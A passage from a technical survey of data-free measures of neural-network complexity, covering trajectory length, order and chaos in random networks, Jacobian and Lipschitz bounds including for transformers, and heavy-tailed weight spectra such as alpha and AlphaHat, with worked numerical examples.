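$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length distortion}] \approx C' \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_0}}\; e^{-5s/8}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n_{L-1}}$$

The factor $C'$ is slightly below 1 and varies with the number of outputs. With five inputs and five outputs, $C'$ is about 0.95. The expected distortion is then about 0.89 for twenty hidden layers of 200 units and about 0.51 for twenty layers of 20 units, so the curve gets shorter with depth.

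The growth vanishes because two effects cancel. A random layer multiplies the squared length of a small step by $\sigma_w^2$ on average, and ReLU then removes about half of it by switching off about half the units. The net factor is $\sigma_w^2/2$, which is 1 when $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. The squared length then stays constant on average, but its random fluctuations from layer to layer make the average length shrink slightly. The shrinkage is greater in narrow layers, where the fluctuations are larger.

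The expected length grows exponentially with depth only if the initial weights are larger than He initialisation prescribes, and it shrinks exponentially if they are smaller. Making the weights $c$ times the He values changes the expected length by a factor of $c^L$. Over 50 layers, $c = 1.1$ multiplies the length by about 117 and $c = 0.9$ multiplies it by about 0.005.

In the worst case, each layer's most stretched direction lines up with the next layer's, and a tiny step grows exponentially even at He initialisation. Random layers are independent, so this alignment is very unlikely. Hanin and colleagues show that the typical stretch is at most exponential in the ratio of depth to width, the same ratio that limits the expected number of linear regions. Their theorem covers untrained, fully connected networks. In preliminary experiments, untrained convolutional networks and untrained networks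 with skip connections also shortened curves modestly as depth grew.

### Order and chaos in random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, developed a theory of very wide random networks that allows other activation functions. Their main example is tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between $-1$ and 1. The central quantity is

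$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\; \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\, z\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function, $z$ is a standard normal variable, and $q^*$ is the value the average squared pre-activation settles to, often after only about four layers. On average, one layer multiplies the squared length of a small disturbance by $\chi_1$.

If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase and nearby inputs move apart. Over 20 layers, a small squared distance grows about 38-fold when $\chi_1 = 1.2$ and shrinks by a factor of about 87 when $\chi_1 = 0.8$.

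For tanh networks without biases, the boundary between the phases is at $\sigma_w = 1$. Random biases raise it because they add the same vector to every input's signal, making different inputs more alike. For ReLU, the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$ and He initialisation is exactly on the boundary. This agrees with the corrected result on curve length.

A chaotic tanh network tangles a curve as well as lengthening it, because its units stay between -1 and 1 and a curve that stretches at every layer has to fold back on itself. A ReLU network with large weights can lengthen a curve just by enlarging it. Poole and colleagues point out that even a straight segment can be long, so they also measure how much the curve's direction turns in total. This total is zero for a straight line and 360 degrees for a circle of any radius. Unlike length, it stays the same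 if all the outputs double. They find that in the chaotic phase, total turning grows exponentially with depth but not with width.

The theory is exact only as the width goes to infinity, although simulations with 1,000 units per layer matched it closely. It also assumes random weights, so it describes networks at initialization but not after training.

### Curve length during training

Raghu and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, both from weights with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and without batch normalisation. At several points in training, they passed a circular curve between two data points through each network. At the start, the curve's length did not grow exponentially with depth in the CIFAR-10 network, which surprised them but is what the corrected theorem would suggest. During training, the curve lengthened in both networks, and in the CIFAR-10 network its length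 began to grow exponentially with depth. The weights also grew in every layer, which fits the rule that the effect of slightly larger weights at every layer compounds with depth.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation layers shortened the curve after a few hundred training steps. Raghu and colleagues then replaced these layers with ones that penalised length directly. The network performed about as well as with batch normalisation and much better than with neither type of layer. However, the new layers also rescaled the signals passing through them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shorter curves.

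Another of their experiments suggests that trained networks amplify disturbances. Adding noise of size 0.25 to the first layer's weights lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 70 percentage points, while the same noise in the fifth layer lowered it by barely two. An early disturbance has more layers in which to grow, though layers also differ in ways unrelated to their depth.

Training does not always lengthen the curve. The group's earlier survey found that training shortened it when the initial weights were large.

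### The Jacobian near the data and away from it

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran the largest experiment on Jacobians, in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They computed the Jacobian after softmax, the function that turns a classifier's output scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and averaged its Frobenius norm over test images. This doesn't require the images' labels.

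Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings, including widths from 1 to 65,536 units and depths of up to 65 layers. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 uses the 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly. Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They call the relationship strong and show it in scatter plots rather than with a correlation coefficient. The same pattern held on CIFAR-100, MNIST and FashionMNIST.

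They also trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect. The generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm were both smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with shifted and flipped copies of the training images than without them, with ReLU than with an activation function that levels off, and with small batches than with the full dataset. The number of region boundaries along a path tracked the generalisation gap less well. It failed to do so when batch size varied, and across networks of different sizes it mostly reflected the number of units.

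The restriction to networks with perfect training accuracy is essential because a network that outputs the same probabilities for every image has a Jacobian norm of zero. As with absolute deviation, you need labels to tell whether a low value is a good sign.

The norm also depends heavily on where in input space you measure it. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and moved the input around an ellipse through three training images. The norm fell sharply near each image and rose between them. It rose less when all three images showed the same digit, because blends of one digit look more like real digits. Along random ellipses far from any data, the norm was roughly uniform.

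Some of that drop may reflect the network's confidence more than the shape of the function that computes its class scores. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the difference between the scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. Networks are usually most confident on their training images, so the softmax alone would make the Jacobian small on those images.

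The same formula explains why the norm can fail on individual images. The slope is just as small when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, so a small norm doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct prediction. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images whose norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, so a high value is more informative than a low one.

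### Adding noise instead of computing derivatives

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, use a cheaper measure. They add random noise to each input, average the resulting changes over the $K$ output scores, and take the variance:

$$S = \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[f_k(x + \varepsilon) - f_k(x)\big]\right)$$

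The scores $f_k$ are the network's outputs before the softmax. Among convolutional networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, the correlation between $\log S$ and the logarithm of the test loss was 0.97. Some of these networks started from standard normal weights, which are very large for a wide layer. In an untrained fully connected network, each 500-unit hidden layer with such weights multiplies $S$ by 250. The correlation therefore covers a much wider range of sensitivities than ordinary training would produce.

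A comparison of VGG and ResNet networks gave a lower figure and showed how much the softmax matters:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm after softmax | 0.12 |
| Jacobian norm before softmax | 0.41 |
| $S$ after softmax | 0.38 |
| $S$ before softmax | 0.65 |

Novak and colleagues had found the opposite, that the Jacobian before the softmax predicted test performance less well than the one after it. The two teams used different networks. Novak and colleagues also predicted the gap between training and test accuracy, while the other team predicted the test loss, which depends on how large the class scores are as well as on which class scores highest.

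Forouzesh and colleagues justify $S$ with a rough calculation that links it to the variance part of the test loss, which comes from differences between training runs. The calculation assumes that the training loss is close to zero, and it fit poorly when there were few training images. They also note that $S$ ignores the labels, so it cannot fully capture the effect of wrong labels.

The definition also averages the changes in the scores, which keeps only the shift common to all of them, and softmax ignores that shift. If noise raises one of two scores by 3 and lowers the other by 3, the average change is zero, although the predicted class may flip. $S$ can therefore work only if the common shift and the differences between scores tend to grow together, which is plausible when networks differ mainly in the overall size of their outputs.

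### Trapping the Lipschitz constant between two bounds

The exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, so researchers trap it between an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. It follows from $J(x) = W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1$, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms and the on-off matrices $D_\ell$ cannot lengthen a vector. For the lower bound, a maximum over all inputs is at least as large as the maximum over any sample $S$ of them:

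$$\max_{x \in S} \lVert J(x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; C \;\le\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L+1} \lVert W_\ell \rVert_2$$

Computing the upper bound requires only the parameters, but rescaling a single unit changes the result. The lower bound avoids this problem because it depends only on the function, though computing it requires inputs.

A two-layer network without biases shows the gap between them:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = 3\max(0, x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2)$$

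The spectral norms are 3 and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the upper bound is 6.71. If the sample contains only the inputs $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the Jacobians are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, with norms 3 and 2, so the lower bound is 3. The true constant is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.61$, and the Jacobian norm reaches it only where both coordinates of the input are positive.

The upper bound is too high here because the first layer stretches most along $x_1$, while the second gives more weight to the other unit. The bound can also be too high when two units are never active together. For example, the network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ computes $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but both of its layers have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the upper bound is 2. Overestimates like these multiply with depth.

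*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) measured upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of real networks. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and the upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. The upper bound is valid but so loose that we can learn almost nothing about the network from it.

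The lower bound seems to be much closer than the upper bound to the true Lipschitz constant near the data. Khromov and Singh trained a small classifier on two-dimensional points and evaluated the Jacobian at a million points across the input square. The largest norm was 144.2. The lower bound, computed from the training points alone, was 135.8, and the upper bound, the product of spectral norms, was 389.1. The function was steepest near the decision boundary, and some training points lay close to it.

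Nobody can cover an image space with samples that way, so they instead took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms in a ResNet18 and blended them to look for steeper regions. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This makes much steeper regions near the data less likely, but it doesn't rule out a narrow steep region that the blends missed.

Computing the lower bound from every ImageNet training image at one checkpoint would take almost as much compute as a whole training run. There are about 1.2 million images, and the Jacobian for each has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 images for the ResNet50.

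### How the bounds move with training and with width

Both bounds rise during training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals that stand in for digits:

| Width of hidden layer | Growth of lower bound | Growth of upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

The two bounds differ by a factor of four on how much the wider network's sensitivity grew. The parameter-only bound alone would suggest that extreme width nearly stops this growth, but the sampled Jacobians suggest that width only reduces it.

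If two training inputs are a distance $d$ apart and their outputs must differ by $\Delta$, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least $\Delta/d$. A network that starts out nearly constant therefore has to become steeper to fit targets that vary, so rising sensitivity early in training is weak evidence that the network is becoming needlessly complex.

Width produces a more interesting pattern. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR images, in some cases with 20% of the labels wrong. They tracked what they call the empirical Lipschitz constant, which is in fact an average and not a maximum:

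$$\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert J(x_n) \rVert_2^2\right)^{1/2}$$

As width grew, this quantity rose until the networks were just wide enough to fit every training label, then fell. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, it peaked at a width of 14 for the convolutional networks and 5 for the ResNets. Test error peaked near the same widths, then fell for the second time. Khromov and Singh independently found a similar peak in both the upper and lower bounds for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100.

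Like absolute deviation, sensitivity does not match test error for the narrowest networks, whose sensitivity is low because they have not fitted the data.

The peak did not depend on real images, which is the most useful result for someone who has only a model's weights. Gamba and colleagues found it when they evaluated the Jacobian on unseen test images and on random noise, and also in the product of spectral norms. Random inputs hid important changes in local complexity, but here they gave the same ordering of widths as real images. That ordering holds within one family of networks trained in one way.

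Gamba and colleagues link the pattern to the parameters through a duality between a layer's weights and its input. When a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, the output's derivative with respect to $W$ contains $h$, its derivative with respect to $h$ contains $W$, and the two derivatives share all other factors. So if the output barely changes when the weights change, it cannot change much when the input changes, unless the first layer's weights are very large or some inputs are very small. They also found that wide networks fit the data in fewer epochs and moved relatively less from their initial weights. These observations are consistent with each other, but they don't establish which one causes the others.

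Within a single training run, the same measure has only been seen to rise or level off. In narrow networks it soon reached a plateau. Near the critical width it kept rising as the training error fell, and in wide networks it rose quickly, then slowly. A measure that never falls cannot track a test loss that rises and then falls. It can rank networks of different widths, at least beyond the narrowest, but there is no reason from these runs to expect it to reveal a second descent over training time.

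Training on wrong labels can also raise or lower sensitivity. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. At a given width, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose with the amount of shuffling while the network could still memorise the labels, and fell once it no longer could. A network that cannot memorise random labels does best by giving the same output for every input, which may also explain the collapse in region counts.

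### Larger outputs, same predictions

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 2 doubles every output score. The predicted classes stay the same, but the trajectory length, the Jacobian norm before the softmax and the Lipschitz constant all double. This matters in practice because training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, tends to make the outputs larger.

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes it equals $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct class's score minus the other's. This never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can always lower the loss further by enlarging all its scores. Take one image with $m = 4$ and a misclassified one with $m = -2$, and suppose the score difference has a slope of 1 in some input direction:

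| | Original network | All scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correctly classified image | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Loss on the misclassified image | 2.13 | 4.02 |
| Slope of the score difference | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of the probability at the correctly classified image | 0.018 | 0.0007 |

The predictions are identical, but sensitivity has doubled when measured before the softmax and fallen about 26-fold when measured after it. Two researchers could therefore report opposite trends from the same stretch of training.

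The doubling can also create a correlation between sensitivity and test loss. Larger scores increase the loss on confident mistakes, so the average test loss can rise along with sensitivity while accuracy stays the same. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a classifier's outputs by $\alpha$ leaves its accuracy unchanged but divides the test loss by roughly $\alpha$ and $S$ by $\alpha^2$. Some of the correlation of 0.97 could therefore come from differences in output size. They suggest first rescaling the scores so that the probabilities match the network's actual accuracy, but this normally requires labelled examples.

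Larger outputs only partly explain these results, however. Khromov and Singh repeated their experiments with mean squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot a fixed target, so enlarging them indefinitely doesn't keep lowering the loss. The bounds still grew during training and still peaked near the critical width.

A simple correction that requires no labels is to divide the Jacobian norm by the typical spread of the output scores over the same inputs, so that doubling all the scores doesn't change the result. Another option is to measure the total turning of the output curve, which doesn't depend on the curve's size. At a minimum, a claim that training has made a network more complex should come with a check that its outputs haven't simply become larger.

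### Transformers and inputs without a limit

Transformers cause a more basic difficulty because self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, according to a proof by Kim and colleagues cited in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). For each token (a piece of text or image, represented by a vector), self-attention computes a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights from a softmax over dot products between vectors computed from the tokens.

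The smallest case has two tokens that are single numbers, $a$ and $b$. If attention uses them directly, the first token's new value is

$$y = p\,a + (1 - p)\,b, \qquad p = \frac{e^{a^2}}{e^{a^2} + e^{ab}}$$

At $a = 0$, the two weights are equal, and the derivative of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac{1}{2} + b^2/4$. With $b = 10$ the slope is 25.5, and with $b = 100$ it is 2,500.5. The $b^2$ term arises because a small change in $a$ shifts the weights in proportion to $b$, and that shift moves the average in proportion to $b$ again. The slope therefore grows without limit as $b$ increases, so no constant bounds it for every $b$.

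*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) uses a result by Castin and colleagues that attention does have a Lipschitz constant when all inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$. In the example, keeping $b$ between $-10$ and 10 limits the slope at $a = 0$ to 25.5. A language model's input vectors come from a finite vocabulary, so in practice the inputs are always bounded. But the constant depends on the range of inputs a study assumes.

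Engineers can also design the limit in. According to *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), attention cannot stretch distances if the vectors entering it have unit size. For larger vectors the bound becomes

$$\max\big(1,\; \lVert v \rVert \max(\lVert q \rVert, \lVert k \rVert)\big)$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the vectors that determine the weights and $v$ is the vector that attention averages. If all three have size 10, the bound is 100. Another design described in the review bases the weights on distances between tokens instead of dot products. Its bound doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, though it still depends on the number of tokens.

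Even with bounded layers, a bound for the whole model can be very loose. Each transformer block adds its output to its input, and the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A block that adds a function with constant 1 to its input can therefore have a constant of up to 2, so 24 such blocks have a bound of $2^{24}$, about 17 million. As with the ResNet50, the calculation assumes that every block stretches the same direction as much as it can.

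Bounds for particular inputs can be tighter. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive one that depends on how a token spreads its attention. The softmax is barely sensitive to small changes in its inputs when nearly all the weight is on one token, and most sensitive when two tokens share the weight equally, as in the example at $a = 0$. Yudin and colleagues also turn the bound into a training penalty to keep each attention block's sensitivity low.

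Sampled Jacobians can be used even when a network has no global Lipschitz constant, because they measure steepness only at the inputs you choose. Khromov and Singh used them to track a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet images, and reported only a lower bound on the constant because no upper bound exists. Gamba and colleagues found that steepness averaged over inputs rose and then fell as vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 were made wider, much as in convolutional networks.

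## Norms and heavy tails in weight spectra

The singular values of a weight matrix can be computed without inputs, unlike local complexity and sampled Jacobians. Multiplying the largest singular value of each layer gives the loose Lipschitz bound from the last section. Other measures use all of a layer's singular values, and the most ambitious is based on a theory that their distribution shows how well the layer has been trained.

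### From a layer to its spectrum

Take a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N \ge M$ (otherwise transpose it), and compute

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^\top W$$

The $M$ eigenvalues of $X$ are the squared singular values of $W$ divided by $N$, and a histogram of them shows the layer's weight spectrum. Dividing by $N$ only rescales the eigenvalues, and some papers leave it out. A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters contains nine weight matrices, one for each position in the filter.

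At random initialisation, the spectrum has a known shape. If the entries of $W$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the histogram for a large matrix approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law:

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda^+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda^-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda^{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2, \qquad Q = \frac{N}{M}$$

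Apart from small fluctuations, all the eigenvalues lie between $\lambda^-$ and $\lambda^+$. With $\sigma = 1$, that range is 0 to 4 for a square matrix and 0.25 to 2.25 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns.

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, compared the Marchenko-Pastur law with the spectra of trained layers. They retrained LeNet5, a small digit classifier from 1998, and examined a layer of 2,450 by 500 weights. Most of its eigenvalues formed a bulk below about 3.5 that the law fitted very well. A few extended past the bulk's edge, up to about 5, and several more were clearly separate from the bulk, the largest near 25. In a layer of the much larger AlexNet, from 2012, no Marchenko-Pastur curve fitted well, and the bulk had no clear edge.

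For large models, Martin and Mahoney describe the upper end of the spectrum with a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$. Doubling the eigenvalue cuts the density to a quarter if $\alpha = 2$ and to a sixteenth if $\alpha = 4$. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore means a heavier tail, with a larger share of very large eigenvalues.

A heavy tail alone doesn't prove that a layer has learned anything. If the entries of an untrained $W$ are drawn independently from a heavy-tailed distribution, with density falling as $1/x^{1+\mu}$ for some $\mu$ below 2, the spectrum has a tail exponent of $1 + \mu/2$ (1.75 when $\mu = 1.5$). Martin and Mahoney use such matrices to model strongly correlated weights and do not claim that the individual weights of real networks follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Shuffling the entries of $W$ can help distinguish a tail caused by correlations from one caused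 by heavy-tailed entries, because it destroys correlations between weights but keeps their sizes.

### Measures of size and shape

Each of the main measures is a simple function of the eigenvalues. The last column gives its value, computed without dividing by $N$, for a layer where $W^\top W$ has eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i}$, the square root of the sum of squared weights | 3.87 |
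| Spectral norm | $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$ | 2.83 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \lambda_i \,/\, \lambda_{\max}$ | 1.88 |
| Alpha | The exponent $\alpha$ of a power law fitted to the tail | 1.96 |
| The layer's term in AlphaHat | $\alpha \log_{10} \lambda_{\max}$ | 1.77 |

The two norms measure the size of the weights. Stable rank and alpha measure the shape of the spectrum, so multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change them. Stable rank is 1 when a single direction dominates and equals the number of columns when all the eigenvalues are the same.

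AlphaHat combines size and shape. For a network with $L$ weight matrices it is the average

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \log_{10} \lambda_{\max,\,l}$$

and smaller values are supposed to mean a better network. The logarithm makes AlphaHat sensitive to units. Dividing the four eigenvalues by 100 leaves alpha at 1.96, but the largest eigenvalue becomes 0.08, its logarithm becomes $-1.10$, and the layer's term drops from 1.77 to $-2.15$. When the logarithm is negative, a larger alpha lowers AlphaHat instead of raising it. Two AlphaHat values are therefore comparable only if both calculations scale the eigenvalues in the same way.

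### Estimating alpha by hand

To estimate alpha, choose a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ where the tail begins and keep the $n$ eigenvalues at or above it. A power law that starts at the cutoff has the density

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\lambda_{\min}} \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most likely is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i / \lambda_{\min})}$$

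For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 with a cutoff of 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. They add up to 4.159, so $\alpha = 1 + 4/4.159 \approx 1.96$.

Alpha depends heavily on the cutoff. Starting the tail at 2 keeps three of the four eigenvalues and gives an alpha of 2.44, while starting it at 4 keeps two and gives 3.89. Four eigenvalues are far too few for a serious fit, but in real layers too, a cutoff that is too high leaves a short, steep tail and makes alpha too large.

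Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher chooses the cutoff by trying many values and keeping the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the fitted law and the eigenvalues. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) reports that the fit works very well for alpha between 2 and 4 and is imprecise outside that range, especially above it.

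Conventions also differ between studies. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hill estimator, which counts only the eigenvalues above the cutoff. In the example, that gives $1 + 3/4.159 \approx 1.72$. The difference is small when the tail contains hundreds of eigenvalues.

### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation starts from the idea that training gradually builds correlations into random weights. These correlations are supposed to help a network generalise even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay. The theory treats a trained matrix as random noise plus a learned signal, and sorts layers into "5+1" phases as the signal grows:

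1. Random-like: the spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law.
2. Bleeding-out: some eigenvalues spread just past its upper edge.
3. Bulk+spikes: a few large eigenvalues stand clear of the bulk, as in LeNet5.
4. Bulk-decay: the bulk starts to lose its Marchenko-Pastur shape.
5. Heavy-tailed: the spectrum follows a power law, and no edge separates signal from noise.
6. Rank-collapse, the "+1": many eigenvalues fall to about zero.

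To test the theory, Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As the batches shrank, the spectra of the fully connected layers moved from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. But batch size could have changed both the spectrum and the accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that the heavy tail caused the improvement.

More recent work interprets particular values of alpha. According to *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), a layer with an alpha above about 5 or 6 is still close to random. Layers between 2 and that limit typically generalise better, with 2 as the ideal, and layers below 2 may have overfitted. By this standard, the example layer would be slightly overfitted with a cutoff of 1 and healthy with a cutoff of 2.

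The theory does not settle why the tails form. Martin, Peng and Mahoney mention noise in the training algorithm as one possible cause and doubt that a single mechanism explains every case. The next section covers another explanation, based on free energy.

### Tests on public models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested whether these measures can rank finished models without any data. They took series of image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet and compared the measures with the published accuracies. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 in size when a measure puts every pair of models in the right order (or every pair in the reverse order) and 0 when it does no better than guessing. The table gives its size for three of the measures, with the logarithms of the norms averaged over layers:

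| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These correlations are high for measures that use only the weights. AlphaHat's advantage comes mainly from the ResNets. In the series of 19 ResNets, it ordered about 162 of the 171 pairs correctly, compared with about 153 for either norm. For the VGG and DenseNet models, a linear fit to the spectral norm predicted error slightly better than a linear fit to AlphaHat.

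The small series are weak evidence. A measure unrelated to accuracy would, by chance, rank four models in exactly the right order or exactly the reverse one time in twelve. Models within a series also differ mostly in depth. The five ResNets become more accurate as they get deeper, so counting layers gives the same perfect ranking.

Martin and colleagues also found that norms often fail to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones, such as those trained on too little data. Average alpha did better at this, but it was worse than AlphaHat at ranking good models of different depths.

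Hu and colleagues cite the ImageNet study and its counterpart for language models, *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, as evidence that among models of similar architecture, the well-trained ones tend to have a lower average alpha.

### Norms across thousands of networks

The public models were all reasonably good, so a harder test is to vary the training settings deliberately. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They aimed to stop each network at the same training loss, then compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap. A measure that captures harmful complexity should correlate positively with the gap.

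| Measure | All networks | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound based on the product of spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Frobenius norm of all the weights | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.91 | 0.00 |

(Dropout randomly switches off units during training. The path norm is built from products of weights along the paths through the network.)

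The spectral bound predicted generalisation in the wrong direction more often than the right one. A product of norms usually grows with each added layer, so the bound largely tracked depth and predicted worse generalisation for deeper networks, but in this collection deeper networks generalised better. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that most of the bound's predictive information came from depth.

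A high overall correlation can be misleading because it may reflect only depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that identifies depth perfectly but is otherwise random would score 0.36 across all the networks, almost the same as the path norm. To distinguish the two measures, they computed the correlation within groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. The path norm still scored 0.31, while the depth-only measure fell to 0.11.

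The path norm is less dependable than this suggests. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. With SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training images. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. Lowering Adam's learning rate raised it above 100,000. Test error barely changed between the three training setups.

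*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the earlier study and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Averaging over many settings had hidden these failures.

### A Simpson's paradox

Alpha has a related problem. A Simpson's paradox is a trend that holds within every group but disappears or reverses when you combine the groups. These invented numbers show how it can arise:

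| Network | Alpha | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, first recipe | 2.5 | 72% |
| Shallow, second recipe | 3.0 | 70% |
| Deep, first recipe | 3.5 | 92% |
| Deep, second recipe | 4.0 | 90% |

At each depth, the network with the smaller alpha is more accurate, but across depths, a smaller alpha goes with lower accuracy. The network with the smallest alpha is one of the two least accurate.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in about 150 networks from a contest on predicting generalisation. The organisers had trained groups of networks that had the same depth but different batch sizes, dropout and weight decay. Task 1 had 96 networks for CIFAR-10, and Task 2 had 54 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with test accuracy within each group, averaged over the groups. The theories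 behind all three measures predict negative values.

| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm (average logarithm) | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Alpha | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| AlphaHat | 0.11 | −0.53 |

Among models of the same depth, those with a smaller alpha tended to have higher accuracy, as predicted, but those with a smaller spectral norm tended to have lower accuracy. When Martin and Mahoney pooled all the depths in Task 2, both trends reversed, so only the spectral norm trend matched the prediction. In Task 1, pooling reversed neither trend.

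They argue that AlphaHat works because each of its two factors compensates for the other's failures. The paradox did disappear in Task 2 when they used AlphaHat. In Task 1, however, AlphaHat explained on average only 9% of the variation in accuracy among networks of the same depth, while alpha alone explained 55%. This may be partly because many of the Task 1 networks were overtrained, meaning that test accuracy fell as training accuracy approached 100%. On this evidence, alpha is better suited to comparing training recipes for one architecture than to choosing between architectures.

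### The proportions of a matrix

Alpha can also differ between layers of the same network for reasons unrelated to training. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, the range of a random matrix's spectrum depends on its ratio of rows to columns. Hu and colleagues give the example of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, whose final layer has a 512 by 100 weight matrix. A random matrix of that shape with unit variance has eigenvalues between about 0.31 and 2.08, compared with 0 to 4 for a square matrix. The narrower spectrum tends to make the layer's tail look lighter and its alpha larger, so a well-trained layer can look undertrained.

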